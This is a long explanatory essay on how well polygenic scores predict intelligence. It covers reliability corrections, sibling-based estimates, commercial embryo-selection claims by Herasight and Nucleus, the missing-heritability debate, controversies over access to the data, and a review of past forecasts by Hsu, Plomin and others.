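A test's reliability is the share of the differences in scores that reflects real differences between people. Psychologists can estimate it by testing people twice and correlating the results. For the UK Biobank test this gives 0.607, so about 39% of the differences in scores are noise.

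Random noise doesn't change how many points a person gains, on average, from a higher polygenic score. It does spread the test results out more, so the same gain makes up a smaller part of the total spread. To undo this, researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the reliability. For the effect between siblings:

0.355 / √0.607 = 0.355 / 0.779 = 0.456.

Correcting the variance explained means dividing it by the reliability itself, which raises 12.6% to about 21% and 16.4% to about 27%. The ABCD children's ten tests together had a reliability of 0.803, which gives a corrected sibling effect of about 0.41. Averaging the sibling effects from the two samples, with more weight on the more precise one, gives 0.448, which is the basis for saying that the score correlates at about 0.45 with general intelligence even within families.

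The correction is standard, and the exact reliability makes little difference. Among 29,879 volunteers who retook the test after some years, the two results correlated at 0.647, and using that figure as the reliability would lower 0.456 to 0.441. The correction assumes that the noise is unrelated to people's DNA, and it removes only that noise. If some people are consistently good at short verbal puzzles without being unusually able in general, that skill raises their scores both times and counts as reliable. Herasight's researchers addressed this objection by estimating g from eight UK Biobank tests together, which gave a sibling effect of 0.439. The same approach in ABCD gave 0.435.

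A corrected figure has to be compared with other corrected figures. The ceiling for scores like this one is the SNP heritability of the UK Biobank test, which is about 22% before correction for reliability and about 36% after. Herasight's score captures about three-quarters of what is possible on either scale. Comparing its corrected 27% with the uncorrected 22% would make the score appear to exceed its ceiling.

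### How far off is a prediction for one person?

If a polygenic score explains 16% of the differences in test results, its correlation with those results is 0.4. Someone whose polygenic score is one standard deviation above average, higher than 84% of people, would then have a predicted IQ of 106. The errors in these predictions have a standard deviation of 13.7 points, so 95% of people with that polygenic score would test between about 79 and 133, and a third would test below 100.

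The average error is about 11 points. Guessing 100 for everybody, with no DNA at all, gives an average error of 12.

Polygenic scores are more useful for comparing groups than individuals. The tenth of people with the highest polygenic scores would have an average IQ of about 110, and the lowest tenth about 90. The groups would overlap heavily, but the 20-point gap is useful to a researcher comparing thousands of people. Of two strangers, the one with the higher polygenic score would do better on the test about 63% of the time.

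If the corrected 27% is right, the standard deviation of the errors falls to 12.8 points when the score is used to predict ability itself instead of one noisy test result. With a heritability of 50%, even a perfect score that included the effect of every variant would leave errors with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, because the other half of the differences doesn't come from DNA.

### The critics' case

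Gusev wrote before Herasight published, and some of the numbers he relied on have since changed. He put the best score trained on intelligence at about 2.8% and the best education score at about 6%, and he expected accuracy to stay near those levels for some time. He put the limit for common variants at 19%. If Herasight's 16.4% holds up, his forecast failed quickly, and Herasight's score is already most of the way to that limit. He was right that rare variants added almost nothing, since a score built from damaging mutations in protein-coding DNA explained 0.17%.

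He also compared the scores with the test's inconsistency. When people repeat a set of cognitive tests about a month later, their results differ by around 8 points on average, which is more than the 6.5 points by which a perfect common-variant score would typically move a prediction away from 100. That is a good reason not to take an individual prediction seriously, but not a good reason to think the genetic signal is weak, because inconsistent tests are also why the scores looked so poor.

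Gusev's argument about confounding has held up better. When Lee's team added parents' schooling to a prediction of people's education, the share of the differences that the polygenic score explained fell from 12% to 5%. Partners also resemble each other in education (a correlation of 0.48) and in IQ (0.23), so variants that affect one trait become linked to others in their children. Gusev cited a 2022 study of siblings by Howe and colleagues, which estimated that common variants account for 24% of the differences in cognitive ability overall, but only 14% through direct effects. He treated the 14% as an upper limit that more data could not raise.

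That limit is hard to reconcile with Herasight's result. A direct effect of 0.355 corresponds to 12.6% of the variance, so if the limit is right, the company's score is nearly perfect after training on a few hundred thousand people. Either the limit is too low, Herasight's figure is somewhat too high, or both. The limit could be too low because sibling studies are small and Howe's team combined different tests.

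Gusev also pointed to a negative correlation between variants' direct effects on IQ and the apparent effects of parents' DNA. That correlation disappeared when van den Berg and colleagues imputed the missing test scores, so much of it may have come from which people took the test.

Gusev also pointed out that the accuracy of Privé's score fell from 2.6% in British volunteers to 0.6% in Polish ones, about as low as in Nigerians. Poles are genetically close to the British, so differences in inherited DNA patterns can't explain a drop that large. He blamed differences in upbringing. A simpler explanation may be that many of the Polish volunteers were answering verbal questions in their second language.

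The most direct challenge to Herasight comes from Plomin's own group. In 2025 *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence cognitive abilities* followed British twins from age 7 to 26. According to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*, the researchers separated genetic differences between siblings from genetic differences between families, which go along with family-wide advantages such as money. About half of the scores' predictive power came from differences between families. That share was smaller for height and body mass index, so the method doesn't weaken every score equally.

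Herasight's researchers acknowledged the disagreement and pointed to the 2022 education study, which found a loss similar to theirs. Part of the gap may come from comparing results in different units. If half the variance explained disappears, the correlation falls by only 29%, compared with a 12% fall in Herasight's UK Biobank siblings. The UK Biobank margin of error is too narrow to cover the remaining difference, but the ABCD margin is just wide enough.

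Differences in what went into the scores could explain some of the remaining difference, since Herasight deliberately left out education. Age could also explain some of it, because the twins were children, teenagers and young adults when tested, while UK Biobank's volunteers were middle-aged or older and had left their parents' homes decades earlier. For now, a cognitive score probably keeps between 70% and 90% of its correlation when siblings are compared.

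A much larger sibling study could narrow that range. In October 2026 Loïc Yengo and colleagues published heritability estimates from 500,000 pairs of siblings, about 100 times as many as Herasight had, but included none for cognitive ability or education. The paper cited "ethical restrictions", which Turkheimer (2026), in *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability*, assumed came from 23andMe, the company that supplied the data. He called the omission foolish.

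### Nucleus and the 19%

In September 2026, Nucleus Genomics announced Vitruvian, a set of models that rank IVF embryos by predicted traits. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the intelligence model uses about 7 million variants and explained about 19% of cognitive differences among family members. The company tested its models on about 40,000 UK Biobank siblings of European ancestry. Most of these siblings can't have contributed much to the IQ result, because Herasight found only 4,642 UK Biobank families in which two siblings had taken the reasoning test in person.

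At first sight 19% beats Herasight's 16.4%. But the 16.4% ignores family ties and is uncorrected for reliability, while the 19% is a figure for siblings. Herasight's results can be put in four ways:

| | Family ties ignored | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test as taken | 16.4% | 12.6% |
| Corrected for reliability | 27% | 21% |

Nucleus's 19% belongs in the right-hand column. Radar Digital doesn't specify whether the company corrected it, but another of the company's figures strongly suggests the answer. Nucleus calculates that, out of ten embryos, those with the highest and lowest predictions would differ by 14.3 IQ points on average. (Parents would gain less than this by choosing the top one.) The highest and lowest of ten draws from a bell curve are 3.08 standard deviations apart on average, so the predictions within a family must have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Polygenic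 scores vary about 71% as much among siblings as in the population, so the standard deviation in the population is 6.6 points. That is 0.44 of the 15-point standard deviation of IQ, and 0.44 squared is 19%.

So Nucleus applied the 19% directly to IQ. If the 19% had been an uncorrected result on a two-minute test, the usual correction would have let the company advertise a gap of about 18 points. The model's direct effects would also have explained 31% of the differences in ability, close to the 36% limit for all common variants. The 19% is therefore very probably a corrected figure and should be compared with Herasight's 21%. If so, the two companies' models are about equally accurate, and Nucleus's would explain about 12% of the differences in uncorrected test scores.

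InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026) reports an objection from the computational biologist Lior Pachter, who argued that the company's numbers falsely assume partners don't resemble each other in cognitive traits. Pachter is right, and the 71% does rest on that assumption. Children's polygenic scores vary less when their parents have similar scores, but the correction is probably small. If parents' scores correlated at 0.1, the same arithmetic would give about 13.6 points instead of 14.3.

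On 11 September 2026, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims for its IVF service. It concluded that Nucleus's evidence did not show the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. It also objected to claims about height, eye colour, hair colour and the risk of some diseases. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. In December, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* still listed intelligence among the traits the company offers to predict.

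The Division was right about IQ even if every number from Nucleus is correct. With a correlation of 0.44, the higher polygenic score would identify the more intelligent of two siblings about 65% of the time. The highest score among ten siblings would identify the most intelligent only about one time in four.

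## Why has intelligence been harder to predict than height?

Geneticists often use height as a model for other traits that many variants influence, partly because it is easy to measure reliably, as *A fast and scalable framework for large-scale and ultrahigh-dimensional sparse regression* points out. Forecasters often reasoned from height to intelligence. In 2011 Hsu assumed that variants had similar effects on both traits when he estimated what BGI might find. In 2017 he and his colleagues produced a result for height that made the comparison even more tempting.

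In *Accurate Genomic Prediction Of Human Height*, Lello, Avery and colleagues (2017) trained a predictor on 453,000 UK Biobank volunteers. Their method set the effects of most variants to zero and kept about 20,000. Among volunteers left out of the training, predicted and actual height correlated at 0.64, so the predictor explained about 41% of the variance. Most people were within about 3 cm of their predicted height. Lello and colleagues were "optimistic" that enough data and good measurements could produce similar results for cognitive ability. Hsu later predicted that this could work for most traits in as little as five years, as Genes to Genomes reported in *from sequence to centimeters predicting height from genomes*.

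The journal version of the same work, *Accurate Genomic Prediction of Human Height* (2018), reports a score that explains only 9% of the variation in years of education, using almost as many volunteers as the height score. By then, adding people had nearly stopped improving the height score, but the education score showed no sign of levelling off. Even Herasight's 2026 score, which explains 16.4% of the variation in a cognitive test, is well under half of what the height score reached in 2017.

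### A formula for accuracy

The accuracy of a polygenic score depends mainly on how many people a study includes and how much of the measured differences in a trait the genetic variants can explain. In *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach* (2008), Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams worked out how the two combine. They were mainly interested in disease, but they began with measured traits such as height.

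Suppose the genome consists of M segments that people inherit independently of one another, and set the total variance of the trait to 1. The true effects of all the segments add up to a variance of h², the SNP heritability. A study of N people estimates each segment's effect with some error, which adds about 1/N to the variance of the score. With M segments, the score has a total variance of h² + M/N, but only h² of that reflects real effects. The real share is

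h² / (h² + M/N) = N h² / (N h² + M).

A perfect score would still explain only h² of the differences in the trait, so the variance explained is

R² = h² × N h² / (N h² + M).

The h² term is the upper limit on prediction, and the fraction after it is the share of that limit that a study of N people reaches. A study reaches half the limit when N equals M/h².

When Daetwyler and colleagues simulated measured traits, the formula's errors were at most about 4%. Their simulated people were unrelated, the effects of variants added up, and the score predicted traits in the same population that supplied the data. Real studies seldom meet all these conditions, so they usually do somewhat worse than the formula predicts.

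M depends on the length of the genome and the effective size of the population, according to *Genomic Prediction for Tuberculosis Resistance in Dairy Cattle*. In a cattle breed, a few bulls father a large proportion of the calves, so the animals share long stretches of DNA and M is small. Breeders can therefore make useful predictions from much smaller samples than human geneticists need. For people of European ancestry, M is roughly 60,000. Nobody can count the segments directly, but this figure fits the results for height well.

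With an SNP heritability of 0.5 and 450,000 people, the formula gives about 40% of the variance, almost exactly what Lello and colleagues found. With 100,000 people it gives 23%, a correlation of 0.48, and earlier studies of about that size had reported correlations of about 0.5.

Predictions of height from common variants have since come close to their ceiling. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) used data from 5.4 million people, 12 times as many as Lello and colleagues, but the variants it identified accounted for only about 40% of height differences. The formula gives a maximum of 49% for a sample that large, so the ceiling for common variants may be a little below 50%.

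M describes the DNA of a population, so it is the same for intelligence as for height. The formula gives the same accuracy whether a trait involves a thousand variants or fifty thousand. Daetwyler and colleagues tested this by giving 95% of their simulated segments no effect, and accuracy hardly changed when heritability was 0.5. The number of variants largely determines how soon researchers can identify individual variants, but it matters much less for prediction.

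The number of variants affecting a trait matters somewhat for methods like the one Lello and colleagues used, which search for a limited set of variants. In their simulations of a trait with a heritability of about 0.5, accuracy rose sharply once a study had about 30 people for every variant affecting the trait. By that rule, a trait with 10,000 variants needs about 300,000 people, and a less heritable trait needs more.

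### Accounting for the gap

van den Berg and colleagues estimated the SNP heritability of UK Biobank's reasoning test at 0.20 to 0.23. With a heritability of 0.2 and 270,000 people, about the size of the 2018 intelligence studies, the formula gives 9.5%. That is 30 percentage points below the figure for height. The table goes from one figure to the other by changing one thing at a time, and assumes that a near-perfect test of intelligence would have an SNP heritability of 0.35.

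| Situation | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Height, 450,000 people | 40% |
| Height, 270,000 people | 35% |
| Intelligence, near-perfect test, 270,000 people | 21% |
| The same, but researchers build the score from a two-minute test | 17% |
| The same, but they also check its predictions against a two-minute test | 9.5% |

The largest drop, from 35% to 21%, comes from the lower heritability of intelligence. The next largest, from 17% to 9.5%, comes from checking predictions against a noisy test, but this noise doesn't make the score any worse at predicting ability. Reversing the order of the changes alters the size of each drop, but these two remain the largest.

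Published scores have not always matched the formula. Savage and colleagues' 2018 score explained at most 5.2% of the differences in intelligence among people outside their study, whereas the formula gives about 9%. They had combined 14 cohorts that used different tests, and a variant's effect on one test carries over only partly to another.

Herasight's score, by contrast, is higher than the formula predicts. If the ceiling for the reasoning test is 22%, the formula requires about 800,000 test-takers to reach 16.4%, but the company's training data included only 182,276. The company also had data on related tests and traits, and some modern methods use biological knowledge to judge which variants are likelier to matter, while the formula treats all segments alike. These advantages could explain the result, but they would have to improve the score as much as adding more than 600,000 test-takers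 would. This makes an outside check of the 16.4% more important.

### Better tests or more people?

A measuring rod gives almost the same height every time, while UK Biobank's reasoning test is noisy. More funding could fix much of this problem by paying for either a longer test or enough participants for the errors to average out. The formula shows how much each option would help.

| People | Test | Variance explained in test results | Variance explained in ability itself |
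|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | Two-minute | 9.5% | 17% |
| 270,000 | Near-perfect | 21% | 21% |
| 1 million | Two-minute | 15% | 27% |
| 1 million | Near-perfect | 30% | 30% |

For predicting ability itself, a million people taking the short test are more useful than 270,000 taking a near-perfect one. In the formula, each person who takes the short test provides 57% as much information as someone who takes the near-perfect test (0.2 divided by 0.35). A longer test is therefore the better investment only if it raises the total cost per volunteer by less than about 75%. For volunteers whose DNA is already on file, the test is most of the extra cost, so the short test is usually the better investment.

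This calculation assumes that random noise is the short test's only flaw. According to van den Berg and colleagues, its scores correlate at about 0.55 with general ability as measured by much more thorough tests. If noise were the only flaw, the correlation could be up to about 0.77, so the test must also measure something narrower than general ability. Giving the same test to more people won't correct that.

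Using a narrow test is less of a problem for genetics than for testing individuals. *Genetics and intelligence differences* reports that different cognitive tests correlate with one another at about 0.3 on average, while the genetic correlations between them are typically above 0.6. Most of the variants that affect scores on one test also affect scores on the others, so a study that uses a narrow test can still find many of the variants that affect intelligence. Giving each volunteer several short tests of different kinds would be a sensible compromise.

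The shortage of participants is harder to fix, because most large DNA collections grew out of medical research, and doctors routinely record height but rarely give cognitive tests. Geneticists could therefore gather data on 5.4 million people for height, while the 2026 intelligence study had only about 319,000 people who had taken a cognitive test.

Testing more UK Biobank volunteers would be a cheap way to improve prediction somewhat. About 283,000 of its volunteers of European ancestry have taken the reasoning test, and testing the remaining 172,000 would raise the formula's figure from about 10% to 12%. A much larger gain would require recruiting a new sample or giving cognitive tests to people in existing medical collections. Nothing about the genetics prevents this, and a funder willing to test a million people could probably get a score that explains 25–30% of the differences in ability.

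### Variants that the arrays miss

A score built from common genetic variants could explain at most about 35% of the variance in intelligence, even with perfect tests and unlimited volunteers. For height, the limit is 45–50%. Height's limit is higher partly because height is more heritable and partly because of rare variants, which genotyping arrays mostly don't measure.

In November 2025, Wainschtein and colleagues published the best estimates so far of how much rare variants contribute to heritability. They used the whole genomes of 347,630 unrelated UK Biobank volunteers and about 40 million variants, including some found in only 1 in 10,000 copies of the genome. They estimated the heritability of 34 traits from these volunteers, and again from 171,446 pairs of relatives. Using UK Biobank for both estimates avoids differences in how studies measure a trait.

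| Trait | Heritability from whole genomes | Heritability from relatives | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 71% | 88% | 80% |
| Education | 35% | 41% | 85% |
| Reasoning test | 33% | 41% | 81% |

Whole-genome sequencing captured about the same share of heritability for the reasoning test as for height. The average across all 34 traits was 88%. For the reasoning test, the difference between the sequencing estimate and the estimate of total heritability could be due to chance (p = 0.08), though for height it could not. Sequencing therefore doesn't seem to miss an unusually large amount of the heritability of intelligence.

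Rare variants contributed 22% of the whole-genome heritability on average and 43% for education, the highest share of any trait. For the reasoning test, common variants account for 20–23% of the differences in results and whole genomes for 33%, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points, or a third of the total, for rare variants. The same subtraction for height leaves about 20 points, or somewhat under a third. Both results are uncertain because the estimates come from different methods.

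Rare variants therefore limit how well both traits can be predicted, but explain little of why intelligence has been harder to predict than height. The main difference is in total heritability. If the reasoning test's reliability is 0.607, correcting for it raises the heritability estimate based on relatives from 41% to 67%, still well below the 88% for height. More of the variation in intelligence than in height comes from upbringing, schooling, illness and chance, which no DNA test can detect.

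In principle, a score that includes rare variants could do much better than 35%. The whole-genome estimate for reasoning is 54%, give or take nine points, after correcting for the noisy test. But rare variants are hard to find. Across the 34 traits, Wainschtein and colleagues found 11,243 associations with common variants and only 886 with rare ones. Grouping rare variants by gene helps find them in protein-coding DNA, but 79% of the rare-variant heritability lay outside it, which is one reason scores built from protein-coding mutations add so little.

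Wainschtein and colleagues expect rare variants to improve scores by up to 20%. For intelligence, that would raise a common-variant score from 30% to 36%. UK Biobank has already sequenced about 490,000 genomes, so researchers mainly lack volunteers. More money would help with rare variants too, but it would achieve much less per volunteer than with common ones.

The study also revealed a source of error that affects intelligence more than most traits. People born in the same part of Britain tend to share slightly more DNA and have similar schools and job opportunities. The usual corrections for ancestry missed some of this overlap, which noticeably inflated the estimates for education and reasoning. Wainschtein and colleagues therefore also adjusted for birthplace, sorting volunteers into as many as 100 geographic groups. The figures above include their strictest correction.

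### Do twin studies overstate heritability?

Geneticists call the gap between heritability estimates from relatives and estimates from DNA "missing heritability". The gap appears very large for intelligence. Van den Berg and colleagues cite estimates of 60–80% from twin and sibling studies, about three times what they found for common variants.

Much of the gap disappears once the comparison is fair. Twin researchers usually give long tests, and correcting for the short UK Biobank test raises the common-variant figure to about 36%. Adding rare variants raises it to 54%, slightly above the 50% that Deary and colleagues give across all ages and a little below the 60–80% that van den Berg and colleagues cite. The higher range is probably the better comparison, because UK Biobank's volunteers were mostly middle-aged or older, when heritability is higher than in childhood.

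Critics of twin studies think the remaining gap exists because twin estimates are too high. The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike, researchers mistakenly attribute the resulting similarity to genes. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues that estimates from relatives contain "an unbounded amount of environmental confounding". It cites three methods that avoid the assumptions of twin studies, each giving an average heritability of about 30% across a range of traits.

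That average is weak evidence about intelligence, because Wainschtein and colleagues' 34 traits include blood cell counts, sleep duration and number of children. The whole-genome estimate for the reasoning test is 33%, even before any correction for noise.

Other biases lower twin estimates of heritability. *Genetics and intelligence differences* reports a correlation between partners of about 0.40 for intelligence and about 0.20 for height, although Gusev used 0.23 for IQ. When partners resemble each other, their fraternal twins are genetically more similar than the twin method assumes. This reduces the difference between identical and fraternal twins, and therefore the heritability that researchers calculate from it.

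*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* describes people on both sides of the missing-heritability debate who agreed that Wainschtein and colleagues had settled it but disagreed about the answer. Young (2019), in *Solving the missing heritability problem*, had warned that more sequence data would not solve the methodological problems. Whole-genome estimates from unrelated people do not rely on the assumptions of twin studies, but they can still include effects of the homes parents provide.

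Family studies can separate those effects from direct ones, and their results for common variants are fairly reassuring. Van den Berg and colleagues cite a family-based estimate that direct effects account for 19% of the differences in intelligence, plus or minus about five points. That is close to the 20–23% they found in the general population, and higher than the 14% that Gusev treated as an upper limit. Lee and Morris also describe the family-based and population estimates as surprisingly close. No comparable estimate exists for rare variants.

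The twin dispute has little bearing on the most that common variants can predict, because researchers estimate that limit from DNA. It matters more for how much of the heritability would remain unexplained. A score explaining 30% of the differences in ability would capture 60% of the heritability if heritability is 50%, but less than 40% if heritability is 80%.

### Access to the data

Researchers also need permission to study DNA and test scores together, and misuse of such data has made access more contentious. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, covers one case involving data from the ABCD study, which Herasight used to check its score, and from an earlier study of about 9,500 children in Philadelphia.

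The US National Institutes of Health controls access to both datasets. Applicants must be tenure-track professors or senior scientists, have their institution's approval and explain what they plan to do. In 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, applied for the Philadelphia data to study differences in brain size and ability between the sexes. A collaborator who was not eligible for access had called this "a sneaky way" to get data for comparing races. In 2019 the group published a paper attributing differences in intelligence to European ancestry.

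The NIH told Pesta to stop using the Philadelphia data and opened an investigation. About a year later, while still investigating, it approved his request for data on more than 11,000 children in ABCD. It suspended his access in 2021, but by McIntire's count the group produced at least 16 papers claiming biological evidence for racial differences in intelligence. Mainstream geneticists rejected the work as biased and unscientific. Pesta denied misleading the NIH and defended his research.

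The NIH now requires ABCD applicants to complete training and pass a knowledge test. It also discourages "stigmatizing research", a category broad enough to worry people doing legitimate work on intelligence. McIntire found records of 63 incidents since 2007 in which researchers misused NIH genetic data or the agency released it improperly or left it vulnerable to theft. The NIH approved more than 92,000 data requests in that time, so the known failure rate is low. But the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, has warned that the agency lacks the resources to monitor all the downloads and may be missing violations.

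Stricter rules for ABCD alone would barely slow progress in prediction. Adding its 11,000 children to a study of 270,000 people would raise the variance explained by only about 0.2 percentage points, according to the formula. ABCD's data are more useful for checking scores that researchers built from other data, so companies' claims would be harder to test if researchers lost access.

Restrictions on the largest collections hold back research much more, as when a 2026 study of 500,000 sibling pairs left out cognitive traits. Recruitment could also become harder. Several ABCD families told McIntire that they would never have joined if they had known how others might use their children's data, and a new study of a million people would need the trust of many such families.

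## Which forecasts were right?

In the 2010s forecasters began to give specific sample sizes, shares of variance and years, which makes their predictions much easier to check than Plomin and Crabbe's "in a few years". Stephen Hsu, the physicist who worked on BGI's project, made more of these forecasts than anyone else. Many were about the whole field rather than BGI, and he revised them publicly as results came in.

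### Hsu's forecasts

Khan's *I.Q. and genomics* quoted the abstract of a talk from about 2011, in which Hsu thought it likely that researchers would identify genes behind "a significant fraction of total IQ variation" within five to ten years, or by about 2021. He treated results for education as evidence about intelligence, so the 2018 score from James Lee's team counts. It explained 7–10% of the differences in cognitive test results, and the top of that range just reaches the 10% threshold for a useful score. Hsu's forecast was barely right, and only on a generous reading of "identify genes", since a score can predict test results without showing which genes are responsible.

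In his slides from August 2011, Hsu expected governments to pay for sequencing 100,000 to a million people within five years, at a cost of roughly $1 billion. He thought that if someone also measured those people's traits, studies could capture a good fraction of the additive variance in intelligence, which he put at 60% of all differences. No collection of that size with both genomes and test scores existed by 2016. The first intelligence studies with samples in his range came in 2018 and used genotyping arrays instead of sequencing. The best explained 5.2% of the differences with about 270,000 people. That is less than a tenth of the 60%, so 100,000 people were far too few.

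He based his next forecasts on a comparison between intelligence and height. In *Five years of GWAS discovery* (2012) he noted that height studies had found nothing until they reached almost 20,000 people, and that intelligence studies were only then approaching that size. The following February, a study of 17,989 children found no significant variants, and he suggested in *On the verge* (2013) that the first ones might be close. He was right. The first variants for education were found that May and the first for intelligence in 2015, although the intelligence variants took 54,000 people to find, nearly three times as many as height had needed.

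In *First GWAS hits for cognitive ability* (2013), Hsu used the education results to calculate that the strongest variant explained about a twentieth as much variation as the strongest one for height. By the 40/q rule, finding it takes 20 times as many people as finding the height variant. He concluded that cognitive ability would be harder to decode than height, but perhaps not a different kind of problem.

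That August, Muehlhauser interviewed Hsu for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI (*Stephen Hsu on Cognitive Genomics*). Hsu guessed that about a million people with both DNA and test scores would be enough to find most of the additive variance. He said he would be surprised if millions of people did not yield a genetic score that explained 50% of the differences in g. But he declined to say when anyone would assemble such a sample, because he expected test scores to be harder to get than DNA. He thought that within a few years researchers would have genotyped over a million people but would have test scores for only a small fraction of them. This was probably the best forecast of these years. By 2018 the education study had 1.1 million people, and the largest intelligence study had 300,000.

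A year later, Hsu (2014) did give dates, in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*. He imagined a genetic score that explained 60–70% of the differences in a trait, which for IQ would leave a typical error of about 8 points. He thought this would require data from roughly a million people, and he expected samples of that size within five years for height and "perhaps within the next decade" for cognitive ability. Genotyping already cost less than $50 per person, so a single very rich benefactor could have paid for a crash programme with less than $100 million, though nobody seems to have done so.

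The figure of a million depended on how many variants matter. Suppose N variants affect a trait equally and the rarer letter at each has a frequency of p. The number of these rarer letters then has a standard deviation across people of roughly √(pN). Hsu compared the DNA of several thousand people and found that a gap of one standard deviation in height or cognitive ability went with about 40 extra differences. So pN is about 40 squared, or 1,600, and if p is between 0.1 and 0.2, N is between 8,000 and 16,000. The noise in this comparison was 50 to 100 differences, more than the signal, so he could rule out only a number far above 10,000.

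Hsu combined this estimate with simulations of compressed sensing, the method his team later used for its height score. With about 30 people per variant, or 300,000 people for 10,000 variants, the method can find the variants almost all at once. Hsu used about 100 people per variant for his forecast, which gives a million people.

Results for height supported much of this. His team's 2017 score reached 41% with only 453,000 people, and the 2022 study of 5.4 million people found 12,111 variants, close to the 10,000 he had inferred from noisy data. But the height results don't confirm that accuracy jumps at a threshold, because the formula from Daetwyler and colleagues, in which accuracy rises smoothly, fits them just as well.

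Hsu's accuracy forecast was wrong even for height, where genetic scores still explain about 40% of the variance, not the 60–70% he predicted. His estimate of the sample size was roughly right, but he expected too much accuracy from it, because 60–70% is close to the whole heritability of a trait and common variants account for only part of that.

No one collected the sample needed for intelligence. The ten years in his forecast ended in 2024, and the largest study in 2026 still had only about 319,000 people who had taken a test. If a million people took a near-perfect test, the formula suggests that the resulting genetic score would explain 30% of the differences in ability, with a typical error of 12.5 IQ points instead of 8.

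In 2019 Hsu expected accurate IQ predictors in five to ten years, so that forecast runs until 2029. Herasight's score explains 16.4% of the differences in scores on a short test, or about 27% after correcting for the test's noise. The score is a real advance, but it explains less than half of what he had in mind in 2014.

One of Hsu's commercial forecasts has already come true. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* reports that Genomic Prediction, a company Hsu co-founded, tested embryos for a predicted IQ below 75 but would not select for above-average intelligence. It also reports that Hsu believed the public would demand such selection, and that another company would offer it if his did not. Two other companies, Herasight and Nucleus, now offer it.

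### Forecasts from geneticists

The consortium led by Cornelius Rietveld, which found the first genetic variants linked to education in 2013, made a more cautious forecast. Its genetic score explained 2% of the variation in schooling, and the consortium expected that figure to rise with sample size, up to the SNP heritability. It estimated that limit at 22% in two of its samples, give or take about eight points. A 2022 study of three million people reached 12–16%, so the forecast has been right so far.

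*Genetics and educational attainment* used a similar formula to estimate what samples of millions would yield. It also predicted that falling genotyping costs would probably lead to studies of more than a million people for a wide range of behavioural and scholastic outcomes. Studies of that size have been done for years of schooling but not for intelligence.

Plomin and von Stumm (2018), in *The new genetics of intelligence*, had the unusual advantage of knowing the preliminary results of the 1.1-million-person education study from a member of the consortium. The study's score explained more than 10% of the differences in schooling. The previous education score had predicted intelligence slightly better than schooling (4% against 3%), so they expected the new one to explain more than 10% of the differences in intelligence too. It explained 7–10% in the two cohorts that Lee's team tested.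 The forecast narrowly missed because it assumed that a pattern seen in such small percentages would continue.

Plomin and von Stumm also predicted that a study of intelligence itself would explain more than 10% of the variance once it had a million people. No such study exists, so nobody can check this. They expected combined scores for several related traits to explain "substantially more than 10%", and such scores have passed 10% without a study that large. Lin and Plomin reached 12% in 2025, and Herasight's preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, reports 16.4%, with a range of 15.1–17.9%. Plomin and von Stumm also thought that scores built from current chips could safely be expected to approach a ceiling of 25%, which remains an open question.

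They also correctly predicted that consumer DNA companies would routinely offer IQ scores. *Three models* reports that GenePlaza and DNA Land had added them within a few years.

### Forecasts about embryo selection

In a 2013 online discussion, Carl Shulman, who later wrote a paper on embryo selection with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, estimated that using the new education results to choose the best of ten embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by less than 3 points. He thought bigger studies should increase that gain at least severalfold over the decade, and that samples due within two years could be ten times as large.

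The tenfold larger sample took five years and came with the 2018 education study. The gain from selection grew much less than he expected, because it rises only with the square root of the variance explained. The variance explained went from 2.5% in 2013 to at most 10% in 2018, so the gain at most doubled. Tripling the gain would have required a score that explained 22.5% of the variance.

In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen worked out whether the procedure was worth its price in 2016. Gwern estimated that it cost $1,500 plus $200 per embryo for couples already using IVF. After allowing for embryos lost at clinics, the expected gain was 0.4 to 0.7 IQ points. Depending on the value assigned to a point, parents would lose about $360 on average or come out more than $6,000 ahead. Gwern calculated that even at the lowest value, a better genetic score from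 an education study of more than 237,300 people would make selection worth its cost.

Gwern put the limit for common variants at more than 33% of the variance in existing tests, which proved too high. Savage et al. found 19%, and van den Berg and colleagues found 20–23%. Because the gain from embryo selection depends on the square root of the variance explained, lowering the limit from 33% to 22% reduces the largest possible gain from ten embryos only from about 9 points to slightly under 8.

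The blogger Emil Kirkegaard read Gwern's analysis in 2016, agreed that embryo selection wasn't yet worthwhile, and gave a 90% chance that it would be within five years. By Gwern's calculation, the 2018 education study was more than large enough to make it worthwhile, so Kirkegaard was right in theory. But parents still couldn't buy the service in 2021, when Genomic Prediction was screening only for very low scores.

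A few forecasts are still open on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. emilowk (2021), in *How good will the best published polygenic score be for intelligence*, asked what the best published score would achieve in 2026. In late 2025 the estimate from 35 forecasters was 0.259. If that means 25.9% of the variance, it's well above Herasight's 16.4% but close to the company's noise-corrected figure, so the result may depend on which figure counts. The question closes on 31 December.

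Metaculus' *By 2050, will genetic engineering techniques be available which can raise IQ* (2022) asks about a gain of 10 points. Its forecasters put the chance at 58% and later at 64%.

### The sceptics

Turkheimer, the leading sceptic, never said that researchers would find no variants. In *GWAS of Educational Attainment*, he wrote in February 2013 that no sensible person had thought they would find none, because twin studies imply that some variants must be associated with intelligence. He was responding to the study of 17,989 children, which produced a polygenic score that explained an average of 1.7% of the differences in intelligence within three other groups.

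He did not expect the 1.7% to improve with larger samples, because the score already used all the measured variants. This was a mistake, since larger samples make the estimated effects less noisy. The low figure should have been expected from a study of that size. If SNP heritability is 25%, the formula that Daetwyler and colleagues had published five years earlier gives 1.7% for 18,000 people and 20% for a million.

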